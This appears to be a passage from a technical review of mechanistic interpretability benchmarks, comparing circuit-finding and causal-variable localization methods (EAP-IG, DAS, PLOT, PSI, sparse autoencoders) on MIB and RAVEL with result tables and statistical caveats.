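| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.81 |
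| NAP-IG | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.26 | 0.62 |
| IFR | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.71 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | – | 0.20 / 1.17 | – | 0.74 |

EAP-IG-inputs does best on average on both metrics, but a method can do well on one and much worse on the other. On IOI in GPT-2, UGS is nearly level with the best methods on CMD, but its CPR of 0.97 is less than half that of exact patching. We should expect a CPR close to 1 from UGS because it is trained to preserve the model's predictions, and a perfect copy of the model would have a CPR of about 1.

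Methods that select nodes have poor CMD scores, probably because each node brings all of its outgoing edges into the circuit. But one of them, NAP-IG, has the highest CPR of any method on MCQA for both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

The replacement values also affect a method's score. When EAP uses each component's average output instead of its counterfactual value, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 rises from 0.03 to 0.29. This comparison favours counterfactual values because the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits.

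The most surprising result is that exact patching has a far worse CMD than EAP on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures the effects that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of leaving thousands out of a circuit at once.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2's circuit for IOI to illustrate the second problem. In this circuit, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If an experimenter disables them, backup heads take over, so the name movers' effect looks small. Tested this way, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers also held samples of later components at their original values to stop them compensating, the order reversed, with 1.16 for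 the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. But in MIB, exact patching did very well on the same task and model, so backups can't be the whole explanation for its poor CMD on Qwen-2.5.

### Checking against a known circuit

InterpBench has six layers with four attention heads each and solves IOI. Mueller and colleagues know its circuit, so they can score a method's ranking of the edges directly. They use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking should score about 0.5. The random baseline scored 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

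EAP-IG-activations ranks the edges best, at 0.81. Exact patching scores 0.28, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Having too few examples should mostly add noise and pull the score towards 0.5, so it doesn't explain this result well. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, which suggests a systematic error.

The other methods also rank differently on InterpBench than on the faithfulness metrics. IFR and EAP-IG-inputs both score 0.71 on InterpBench, but on GPT-2, for the same task, IFR has a CMD of 0.42 and EAP-IG-inputs has 0.03. EAP with average values scores 0.78 on InterpBench, slightly above EAP with counterfactual values. Ranking methods by CMD may therefore not show which ones find more of the true circuit, although this evidence comes from one small model with a designed circuit.

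### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered the circuit track of a competition based on MIB, the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, with eight methods between them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes three approaches:

- **Ensembling.** Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. They also used the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for training a mask. Their hybrid entry averages all four sets of scores.
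- **Edge selection.** Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they choose edges from them. They recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges that kept switching between helpful and harmful. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges and the rest with the largest scores of either sign. An optimiser assembled the circuit instead of a greedy search.
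- **Path scoring.** Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from the input to the output.

The competition report describes notable gains. It labels all its scores as private-test results, but its baseline rows match MIB's public-test figures, so this table compares the entries with the private-test baselines that Mueller and colleagues published. The table's scores are CPR on the IOI task.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
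|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.39 | 1.20 | – | – |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 2.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | – | – |

In this comparison, the ensemble still beats EAP-IG-inputs, but it barely beats exact patching on GPT-2. Edge selection improves the score only for Llama-3.1. Edge selection's CMD scores were mostly as good as those of the best baselines, but on MCQA with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. The ensemble entry covered only GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, and the competition did not compare running times.

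### Results from 2026

Several papers from 2026 improve the slope estimates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which changes the rules for passing slopes backwards through the network. On Llama-3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for the curvature that a single slope misses, and beats both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings, all on models other than Llama. The main exception was IOI on Gemma-2. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the geometry of the answer tokens' representations instead of slopes, and its scores are similar to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

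Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) brought a much larger improvement. On the private test set, Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. MAttr learns one score per component, as a mask does, but it draws a new circuit size at random at every training step. The highest-scoring components mostly keep their original values, and the others receive mostly counterfactual ones. Training raises the scores of components that increase the logit difference, so one run produces a ranking for all sizes.

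An average of 5.6 means MAttr's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. The training objective encourages this because it sets no upper limit on the logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MAttr's circuits overshoot considerably on IOI in GPT-2, which improves their CPR score but worsens their CMD score. On MIB's public test set, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, beat MAttr's published circuits on CMD.

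MAttr's ranking can still be useful. Arora and colleagues also report compactness, which measures how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, which gives no extra credit for overshooting, MAttr was either the best method or close behind integrated gradients. MAttr's users can also choose a different training loss, including one that penalises overshoot.

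JuntaLearner addresses the backup problem by sampling sets of components and replacing all the components in a set together. In some runs it also holds later components at their original values. It then learns which sets matter most. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a reverse test to faithfulness, in which they replace the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. If the circuit is necessary for its task, performance should fall sharply on that task but not on others. JuntaLearner beat MAttr's published circuits on this test too.

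## Which methods locate a concept best in MIB?

In MIB's causal variable track, a method has to find the variables of the causal models that Mueller and colleagues wrote for each task.

According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a team submits a featurizer, its inverse, and the indices of the coordinates that form the feature for each variable. The team also specifies a layer and a token. The token can vary from text to text. For example, the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question can appear in any of four places, so a team may add a short program that finds it.

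### Scoring the carried 1

The causal model for two-digit addition has three rules:

carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0

tens = first tens digit + second tens digit + carry

ones = last digit of the sum of the ones digits

With "17+25=" as the original input and "30+47=" as the counterfactual, the swap changes the carry from 1 to 0. That gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 tens, and the ones digit is still 2, so the expected output is 32.

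Swapping the submitted feature in the language model succeeds only if the model then answers 32. A feature with no effect would leave the answer at 42, and one that held the whole answer would change it to 77. The method's score is its interchange intervention accuracy over all test pairs. Mueller and colleagues first discard the examples the model gets wrong without any intervention, so the score covers only how the model reaches correct answers.

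What a score means depends on the choice of pairs. Half of the carry counterfactuals are random sums, which change the carry about half the time. The other half always change the expected output. An intervention with no effect should therefore get about a quarter of all pairs right. One pair from the second half has 17 + 75 = 92 as the original and 11 + 71 = 82 as the counterfactual. Setting the carry to 0 turns 92 into 82, which is also the counterfactual's answer, so a feature that copies the whole answer would get this pair right without isolating the carry.

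### Separating an answer's position from its letter

For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Both steps lead to the same answer on an ordinary question, so Mueller and colleagues separate them with counterfactuals that change the order of the options, the letters, or both.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) gives an example in MIB's format. In the original question, the choices for the colour of a banana are A red, B blue, C yellow and D green, so the answer is C.

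| Counterfactual options | Its own answer | Expected output after swapping the position | Expected output after swapping the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green, B yellow, C red, D blue | B | B | B |
| H red, T blue, P yellow, X green | P | C | P |
| H green, T yellow, P red, X blue | T | B | T |

In the last row, the correct option is second in the counterfactual. Swapping the position should therefore make the model output B, the original question's second option. Swapping the letter should make it output T, even though the original question has no option T.

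An intervention with no effect always leaves the answer at C, so it passes one of the three position tests and none of the letter tests. Copying the model's whole answer gives B, P and T, which passes all the letter tests but only one of the three position tests.

### Why indirect object identification uses squared error

To complete the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to avoid the repeated name, John. Earlier research on GPT-2 found four attention heads that lower the repeated name's score. These heads carry one signal for which name is repeated and another for its position in the sentence, and MIB treats each signal as a variable.

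Changing one of the signals can weaken the model's preference for "Mary" without changing its answer. When Muratore and Mathis scored this task by accuracy, an intervention that did nothing got 100% for the name signal. MIB therefore compares the size of the model's preference with a prediction from a linear causal model:

predicted lead = constant + *a* × name signal + *b* × position signal

The lead is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Each signal is +1 if it matches the original sentence and −1 if it doesn't. Mueller and colleagues estimated the constant, *a* and *b* from the model's behaviour. If the predicted lead is 1 and the lead after an intervention is 2.5, the squared error is 1.5² = 2.25. The score is the average squared error over all pairs, and lower is better.

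### DAS has the best layer averages

The table shows part of the results for Gemma-2. For each layer, Mueller and colleagues take the score at the best of the tokens they tried. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the score at the best layer. Muratore and Mathis added the random subspace, which has as many directions as the DAS feature.

| Method | Continent (RAVEL) | Position (multiple choice) | Letter (multiple choice) | Carry |
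|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 31 (35) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 33 (43) |
| Masked PCA directions | 63 (70) | 52 (81) | 57 (96) | 32 (44) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 29 (35) |
| Random subspace | 61 (62) | 33 (33) | 19 (28) | 26 (26) |

MIB reports accuracy for 18 combinations of task, model and variable. DAS has the highest layer average in 17 of them, all except the carry variable in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the causal model. They treat its scores as a target for methods that learn features without such supervision.

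The random subspace shows how much a method can score without locating the concept. For continent, SAE features beat it by 3 points on average, neurons by 5 and DAS by 14. For the language of a city, the random subspace averages 55, which is higher than neurons (54), SAE features (53) and PCA (50) but lower than DAS (62). DAS is the only method whose average across layers is well above random for all three city attributes. The position results are more encouraging, because even SAE features beat the random subspace by 18 points.

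On indirect object identification, the methods are nearly tied for the position signal, with errors of 2.20 for DAS, 2.22 for neurons and 2.24 for PCA. Replacing the heads' whole outputs gives 2.45, and no intervention gives 16.19. DAS has a clearer lead on the name signal, with 2.08 against 2.33 for PCA, 2.35 for neurons and 2.82 for whole outputs. However, Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they reran DAS, worse than the published score for whole outputs. Mueller and colleagues did not test SAEs on this task.

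### Where the lead disappears

Replacing the whole vector scores 100 for the answer letter at its best layer, while DAS scores 97. Near the end of the model, the last token's vector already contains the answer the model is about to give, so copying the whole vector is enough to pass the test for this variable. A high best-layer score for the letter therefore doesn't show that a method has separated the letter from other information in the vector.

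The layer averages are more informative here because the position and the letter share a vector in many layers. Whole-vector replacement averages 61, against 95 for DAS. Position is also the harder variable at the best layer, where DAS scores 93 and whole-vector replacement scores 77.

For the carry in Gemma-2, DAS does no better than the whole vector at the best layer. Both score 35, behind neurons at 43 and PCA and SAE features at 44. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as chance level. A score of 44 is well above the random subspace's 26, but copying whole answers can also raise the score, so it isn't good evidence of a separate carry. On Llama-3.1, DAS scores 54 (65), neurons 47 (58) and SAE features 38 (55), which Mueller and colleagues call faint signs of success. (Versions of the MIB paper disagree on the carry scores. These are from the version that Muratore and Mathis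 could reproduce with the released code.)

Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures. A result on a much smaller network supports this kind of explanation, since DAS can evidently find a carry that a network stores simply. Chang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to add two four-digit binary numbers. The network reads one pair of digits at a time, so it has to pass the carry along in its hidden state. DAS found the carries there with 99.1% accuracy.

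### Are SAE features the weakest?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that masked SAE features did worst apart from whole vectors. They mention multiple choice as an exception, where PCA did very poorly, perhaps because it had only about 100 examples to learn from. Their own scores support a more limited conclusion. SAE features have scores for 16 of the 18 combinations, since Qwen-2.5 had none. This is how often they scored higher or lower than each alternative:

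| SAE features compared with | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Masked neurons | 0 higher, 16 lower | 3 higher, 13 lower |
| Masked PCA directions | 10 higher, 5 lower, 1 equal | 4 higher, 9 lower, 3 equal |
| Whole vector | 15 higher, 0 lower, 1 equal | 6 higher, 9 lower, 1 equal |

SAE features beat PCA more often than they lose to it when scores are averaged across layers. They score 1 to 3 points higher in all six comparisons on the city attributes, but 8 to 17 points lower in all four on the school science questions (ARC Easy). Averaged over all 16 combinations, the two methods are nearly equal, at 57.5 for SAE features and 57.3 for PCA.

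At the best layer, PCA and replacing the whole vector both beat SAE features in most cases. Ranking SAE features second to last is therefore not quite right on either measure.

SAE features never have a higher layer average than neurons, and at the best layer they score higher only three times, by one point each time. They do especially badly on the position of the right answer, where their layer averages are between 51 and 58, compared with 63 to 69 for neurons. The same masking procedure selects both kinds of feature, so training an SAE brought no benefit in these tests, for reasons discussed in the next section.

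### How large a difference is meaningful?

The public test set for multiple choice has only 50 questions. For *n* independent questions and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042

The measured accuracy of a method with a true accuracy of 90% would therefore typically be off by about 4 points in either direction, and an error of 8 points would not be surprising. Each question has three counterfactuals, which reduces the error somewhat. Muratore and Mathis counted 122 usable pairs for Gemma-2 after removing the ones the model gets wrong. If all 122 were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 points, but it is probably higher because several pairs share a question.

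Every method is tested on the same pairs, so some of this luck cancels out when we compare two methods. Still, the gap between 97 and 99 on the answer letter is too small to show which method is better. At the best layer, DAS's 9-point lead over neurons on position is probably real but could be quite a bit smaller or larger. Its 28-point lead over SAE features is far too large to be chance. The city attributes have a test set of 1,000, so the standard error for a score of 75% would be about 1.4 points. Even with that many, the differences of 1 to 3 points between SAE features and PCA are hard to interpret.

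Reporting only the best layer biases scores upward, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Gemma-2 has 26 layers, and each layer's score is already the best of two or three tokens. If all 26 layers had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best layer would show about 88% on average. The bias in MIB should be smaller, because the layers share test questions and differ in true accuracy. It may also differ between methods, since a method that does about equally well at many layers has more chances to score high by luck than one with a single good layer. Choosing the layer on the validation set and scoring it once on the test set would remove the bias.

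The average over layers doesn't have this problem, but it favors methods that find the concept in many layers, including layers where the tokens Mueller and colleagues tried may not contain it. Averaging also doesn't make up for a small test set, because every layer is tested on the same questions.

Scores also vary somewhat between training runs. When Muratore and Mathis repeated their own training three times at one layer of Gemma-2, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. MIB's published scores come from single runs, and Mueller and colleagues say they did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method.

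### Non-linear extensions of DAS

Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the causal variable track of the 2025 shared task. They submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The other is the non-linear featurizer from the earlier RAVEL comparison, which adds an MLP before the tanh to combine features in more complicated ways.

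Here are the scores of the simpler entry on Llama-3.1:

| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) |

The version with the MLP scored within a point of the simpler version on the city attributes. On answer position in multiple choice, it raised DAS's score from 77 (91) to 81 (94), but a difference this small could be due to chance in a test set of this size.

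The gains on cities are large, but it isn't clear that they come from non-linear features. According to the competition report, the MLP is active only during training. If the final featurizer is an ordinary rotation, the team may have found a better way to train linear directions. The unchanged score for the carry doesn't support the idea that DAS missed the carry because of its non-linear form, although one entry is a weak test. The report recommends more checks that the model uses the features these methods find.

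### PLOT searches for the layer first

DAS needs a separate training run for every layer and every number of directions that a researcher wants to try. Chang and colleagues developed PLOT (Progressive Localization via Optimal Transport) to narrow down the search without training any directions:

1. For each variable in the causal model, PLOT records how swapping it changes the answer. If swapping the position changes the answer from C to B, the record contains −1 for C and +1 for B.
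2. For each candidate place in the language model, such as a layer, it swaps the whole contents and records how the scores of the letters change.
3. It matches variables to places with similar records.
4. It uses separate pairs to choose how many of the best matches to combine and how strongly to apply the swap.

The third step uses optimal transport, a technique for moving quantities between two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Let *u*ᵢ be the record for variable *i* and *v*ⱼ the record for place *j*. Leaving out a term that smooths the solution, PLOT chooses the weights Πᵢⱼ that minimise:

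total cost = sum over *i* and *j* of Πᵢⱼ × ‖*u*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖²

Each variable has a fixed amount of weight to distribute, and in the standard form of the problem, each layer must also receive a fixed amount. With two variables and 26 layers, this forces weight onto layers unrelated to either variable. In all five of Chang and colleagues' runs, the standard form selected layer 6 for the answer's position, with 0% accuracy. When they let irrelevant layers receive less weight, PLOT selected layer 17 or 19, with accuracies between 68.5% and 77.5%.

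PLOT can then repeat the matching within the chosen layer to build a feature of its own, or leave that job to DAS. These are the results for multiple choice with Gemma-2, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, every layer | 92 | 87 | 90 | 510 |
| DAS, layers chosen by PLOT | 88 | 87 | 88 | 25 |
| PLOT in two stages, PCA directions | 76 | 96 | 86 | 68 |
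| Masked PCA directions | 77 | 94 | 86 | 15 |
| Masked SAE features | 71 | 80 | 76 | 15 |
| Masked neurons | 79 | 66 | 72 | 14 |

We can't compare these scores directly with MIB's. MIB's public set has only 210 questions, so Chang and colleagues generated 10,000 new ones and tested each variable on 200 pairs. The variable changes in every pair, so an intervention with no effect gets no credit for leaving the answer unchanged. They also score answers more strictly, requiring the model's most probable next token to be the expected letter, whereas MIB accepts a longer continuation that contains the letter after a space.

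DAS again leads on position, by 13 points over neurons, but both methods that use PCA directions beat DAS on the letter. SAE features do better than neurons on average here, because neurons did so badly on the letter. The limit on feature size may explain those poor results. Chang and colleagues allowed at most 1,152 of the 2,304 neurons, and in one run the mask for the letter used 1,142.

PLOT works well for speeding up DAS, cutting the running time by a factor of 20 and lowering accuracy by about 2 points. PLOT's own features are harder to recommend, because masked PCA directions are just as accurate and take less than a quarter of the time. Swapping PLOT's features also differs from an ordinary interchange intervention because PLOT chooses the strength of the swap. It can therefore push a feature past its value in the counterfactual run, to a value that neither the original nor the counterfactual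 text produces.

PLOT reached 99.3% accuracy by swapping individual neurons in a small network that compares two pairs of objects, the same task that the DAS paper used. DAS reached 99.7% but took 184 seconds, compared with 4 for PLOT. Groups of neurons reached only 73% in the DAS paper, but PLOT had more freedom because it could combine neurons from different layers and adjust the strength of the swap.

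### Training on the model's own answers

Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), Muratore and Mathis's method, takes its training targets from the model's own probabilities. The researcher lists the possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and writes a rule for what a swap should do to them. When the variable is the position of the correct option, the possible answers are the question's four labels, in order.

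In one of their examples, the options for the colour of coconuts are labelled X, C, P and A, and "brown" is second. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05. These add up to 0.85, and dividing each by that total gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). This list is the model's probability distribution over the position of the right answer. If most of the weight in the counterfactual question's list is on the fourth position, training adjusts the subspace until the swap changes the model's answer to the coconut question from C to A.

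The results on MIB are close to those of DAS:

| Variable | DAS, published | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Position, multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 76 (92) |
| Position, ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 71 (89) |
| Position, ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 80 (92) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 38 (46) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 52 (64) |

PSI was trained on more data and for longer than the published DAS, so its wins don't show that it is the better method. Muratore and Mathis therefore retrained DAS with the same number of updates as PSI, on answer position at layer 17 of Gemma-2. DAS scored 91.7, and three versions of PSI scored between 89.0 and 92.0. On the city attributes, PSI trails DAS on both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

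These layer-17 scores also vary by type of counterfactual. When only the order of the options changes, DAS and PSI both score 100. When only the letters change, they score about 90. When both change, DAS scores 86 and PSI 79. The two variables lead to different new answers only in this last case, so the overall score overstates how cleanly the features separate them.

Another of their experiments gives good evidence that the features encode position. They trained the features on questions with capital letters as labels, then changed the labels without retraining. With lowercase labels in both questions, PSI and DAS features made the model choose the right option every time. Features taken from questions labelled 1 to 4 still worked on questions with capital letters, with 92–96% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 45–49% in the other direction, from letters to digits, even though Gemma-2 answers 95%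 of the questions with digits correctly. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model doesn't rely on this feature alone when the labels are digits.

Training on the model's own answers also makes it possible to study its mistakes, which MIB leaves out. Gemma-2 gets about a fifth of the ARC Easy training questions wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the model's probabilities for all the training questions and another on the correct answers. They tested both on 111 pairs in which the model gets the counterfactual question wrong. The first subspace transferred the model's wrong choice in 85.9% of cases, and the second in 72.1%. On MIB's score, which uses only questions the model gets right, the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher, at 71.5 against 70.0.

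## Why do supervised intervention methods often beat sparse autoencoders?

The gap between DAS and SAE features has two parts, which may need different explanations. In MIB's test of how Gemma-2 represents the position of the right answer, for example, DAS beat masked neurons by 14 points, and masked neurons beat masked SAE features by another 12.

### Training on nearly the quantity being scored

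DAS trains on the same kind of swaps that RAVEL and MIB score, and an ordinary SAE doesn't, so some of DAS's lead may come from training on the kind of task being tested.

DAS also has more freedom to fit the data than a mask over SAE features. Gemma-2 2B's hidden vectors have 2,304 numbers, so a full rotation has about 2.65 million free parameters, while a mask over a dictionary of 65,536 features has one per feature. *SAEBench* also trained the supervised comparison method for ten passes through its training data, but trained the masks for only two.

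None of this can explain why neurons beat SAE features in MIB, because both masks train on the same interventions with the same loss. Supervision can also help without any training on interventions, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They described each sentence by three attributes, which are the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. Then they built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute:

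vector for "the answer is Mary" = average internal vector over sentences where the answer is Mary − average over all sentences

To change the answer from Mary to Anne, they subtracted the Mary vector and added the Anne vector. In over 80% of cases, edits like this led the model to the same prediction as the real vectors from a counterfactual sentence. The dictionary consists of simple averages, so nobody had tuned it to produce the right outputs.

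SAEs trained on the same kind of sentences did worse than the supervised dictionary, even when Makelov and colleagues let each edit change up to six features. Edits with these SAEs could change which name comes first and, to a small extent, the answer. The test mostly couldn't distinguish the methods on the repeated name, because the prediction was often right without any edit. The supervised dictionary also had an advantage, since its vectors represent the same attributes that the test changes.

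In RAVEL, by contrast, concept labels alone were not enough. The adversarial probe, which trains on labels, scored about the same as the SAE on new entities. The difference may lie in how the concepts are related. In the name sentences, the three attributes vary independently, so averaging over every sentence with Mary cancels out the other two, which is why, according to Makelov and colleagues, simple averages work there. A city's country determines its continent, so an average over Japanese cities contains both "Japan" and "Asia". DAS trains on interventions that must change one and preserve the other, which gives it information that the labels don't. This training objective probably accounts for part of DAS's lead in RAVEL, but it doesn't explain why the SAEs failed to beat neurons.

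### Selecting the wrong features

The classifier that Huang and colleagues used may have selected the wrong SAE features. The best test of this explanation would be to apply a trained mask to the same SAE on Llama2-7B. *SAEBench* ran a similar test, but with different SAEs and a different model.

*SAEBench* runs eight tests on over 200 SAEs of seven types. One test is a version of RAVEL that uses the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A mask determines which features to swap. Half of its 7,000 training examples require the target attribute to change, and half require another attribute to stay the same, as in MDBM. Another 3,000 examples are used for testing.

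The standard ReLU type did worst on this test. Matryoshka SAEs did best when the number of active features per vector was in the usual range. They have a small dictionary nested inside larger ones. During training, the small one has to rebuild the vector on its own, which favors keeping general concepts in it.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores on the same test in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, comparing dictionaries of 524,288 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest feature activations across a batch of vectors, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. BeFOND is Vafaii and colleagues' own method. Scores are in percent, and the last row is *SAEBench*'s supervised method, which combines MDAS with a mask.

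| Method | Training tokens | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 71.9 | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| JumpReLU (Gemma Scope) | 8 billion | – | – | 75.6 |
| BeFOND | 50 million | 80.0 | 85.4 | 82.7 |
| MDAS with a mask | – | – | – | 87 |

The BatchTopK features clearly affect the target attribute, changing it 72% of the time. In the original comparison, swapping the SAE's features changed the model's answer about a city's continent, language or time zone in at most 15% of cases. Better feature selection is probably part of the reason for the difference, but the SAEs, the language model and the data also differ, so we can't tell how much selection contributes.

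For the same reason, the scores can't be compared with those in RAVEL's original table. The newer test leaves out verbs, physical objects and occupations, and it keeps only the 500 entities and 90 templates that the model handles best. Each intervention also has only two other attributes to leave unchanged, compared with five for cities in the original. MDAS scored 60 and 66 on the original test, and a close relative of it scores 87 on the new one. An SAE that scores 75 on the new test therefore hasn't beaten the original MDAS.

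A trained mask also doesn't guarantee success. Chaudhary and Geiger used one to look for separate country and continent features in GPT-2 Small, with neurons as the baseline and DAS as the target. The table shows layer 1 results for DAS, neurons and four public SAEs. Each cell gives two accuracies, first for the attribute that should change and then for the one that should stay the same.

| Coordinates | Swapping the country | Swapping the continent | Average of all four |
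|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 / 99 | 95 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 95 / 51 | 49 / 97 | 73 |
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 48 / 97 | 72 |
| Apollo's SAE, second version | 86 / 33 | 32 / 82 | 58 |
| Apollo's SAE, first version | 84 / 24 | 24 / 81 | 53 |
| Bloom's SAE | 49 / 36 | 37 / 52 | 44 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the best SAE matches the neuron baseline, but that baseline is probably no better than the trivial strategy of swapping everything or nothing. Suppose the two cities in a test pair are on the same continent a little under half the time. Swapping the whole vector would change nearly every country correctly, but preserve the continent only in the same-continent pairs. Swapping nothing would preserve every country, but give the right continent only in those same pairs. Both strategies would score about 73. The neuron masks came close to these extremes, with the country mask swapping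 89% of the neurons and the continent mask 12%. OpenAI's SAE has almost the same pattern of scores, so neither the SAE nor the neuron baseline seems to have separated country from continent.

The DAS result also may not generalize to new cities. Only 40 cities passed the filter, and because city pairs were split at random, the same cities appear in both the training and test sets. GPT-2 Small's hidden vectors have 768 dimensions, so DAS could easily fit directions to those particular cities. The experiment therefore shows only that a linear subspace can separate country from continent for these 40 cities.

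Makelov and colleagues restricted feature selection even less. For each sentence separately, their procedure picked the features whose removal or addition would bring the internal vector closest to the counterfactual one, whether or not those features had a recognisable meaning or served the same purpose in every sentence. Even so, SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more features before the edits had a measurable effect. Selecting features with a classifier may well have hurt the SAE in RAVEL, but these tests suggest that better selection wouldn't have closed the gap.

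### Damage from reconstruction error

Some SAEs damage the model's knowledge of cities even before a swap. Bloom's SAE was among those that made GPT-2 Small lose about half of its correct answers at layer 1, and it had the lowest score in the table.

But OpenAI's SAE, which preserved nearly all the answers, still scored 22 points below DAS, so lost knowledge can explain only a small part of its gap. At layer 5, Bloom's SAE preserved fewer of the answers about countries (77%) than the two Apollo SAEs (83% and 84%). Yet when the mask had to change the country and keep the continent, Bloom's SAE scored 64 and both Apollo SAEs scored 44.

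(One of the layer 1 results is hard to understand. With the second Apollo SAE, reconstruction alone left about 1% of the answers correct, yet 86% of its country swaps gave the right country. The two measurements may have treated the reconstruction differently.)

Two other tests remove the damage directly. MIB adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after each swap, and SAE features still never beat neurons when scores are averaged across layers. *SAEBench* tried the same repair on its version of RAVEL, and it often lowered the score by about two points. The drop would make sense if the error contains part of the concept, because adding the error back would keep that part at its original value.

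Makelov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their edits worked better when they started from the real internal vector than from the SAE's reconstruction. Even with this advantage, their SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. Reconstruction damage is a problem for some SAEs but a poor explanation of the gap in general, though the information missing from the features may still matter.

### Split and absorbed concepts

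In feature splitting, an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features. For example, a feature for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words that begin with S might stay inactive on "short" because the feature for the word "short" already includes that information.

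The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the hidden vector for Tokyo has 3 units along an "Asia" direction and 4 units along a perpendicular direction for everything else about Tokyo. With a feature for each direction, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. A single "Tokyo" feature that points along their sum reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The single feature also helps a top-*k* SAE, because it uses one of the *k* places instead of two. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that both kinds of SAE favour absorption in a model with two features.

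Absorption should do more harm than splitting on RAVEL when the mask can select any number of features. If an SAE splits "Asia" into five features, the mask can swap all five. But if the "Tokyo" feature has absorbed "Asia", swapping it moves Tokyo's language and country into the Paris vector along with its continent, and leaving it out moves none of them.

In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs did best on both the absorption test and RAVEL, which fits the absorption explanation. But they differ from the other SAEs in several ways, so low absorption may not be the cause of their good RAVEL scores.

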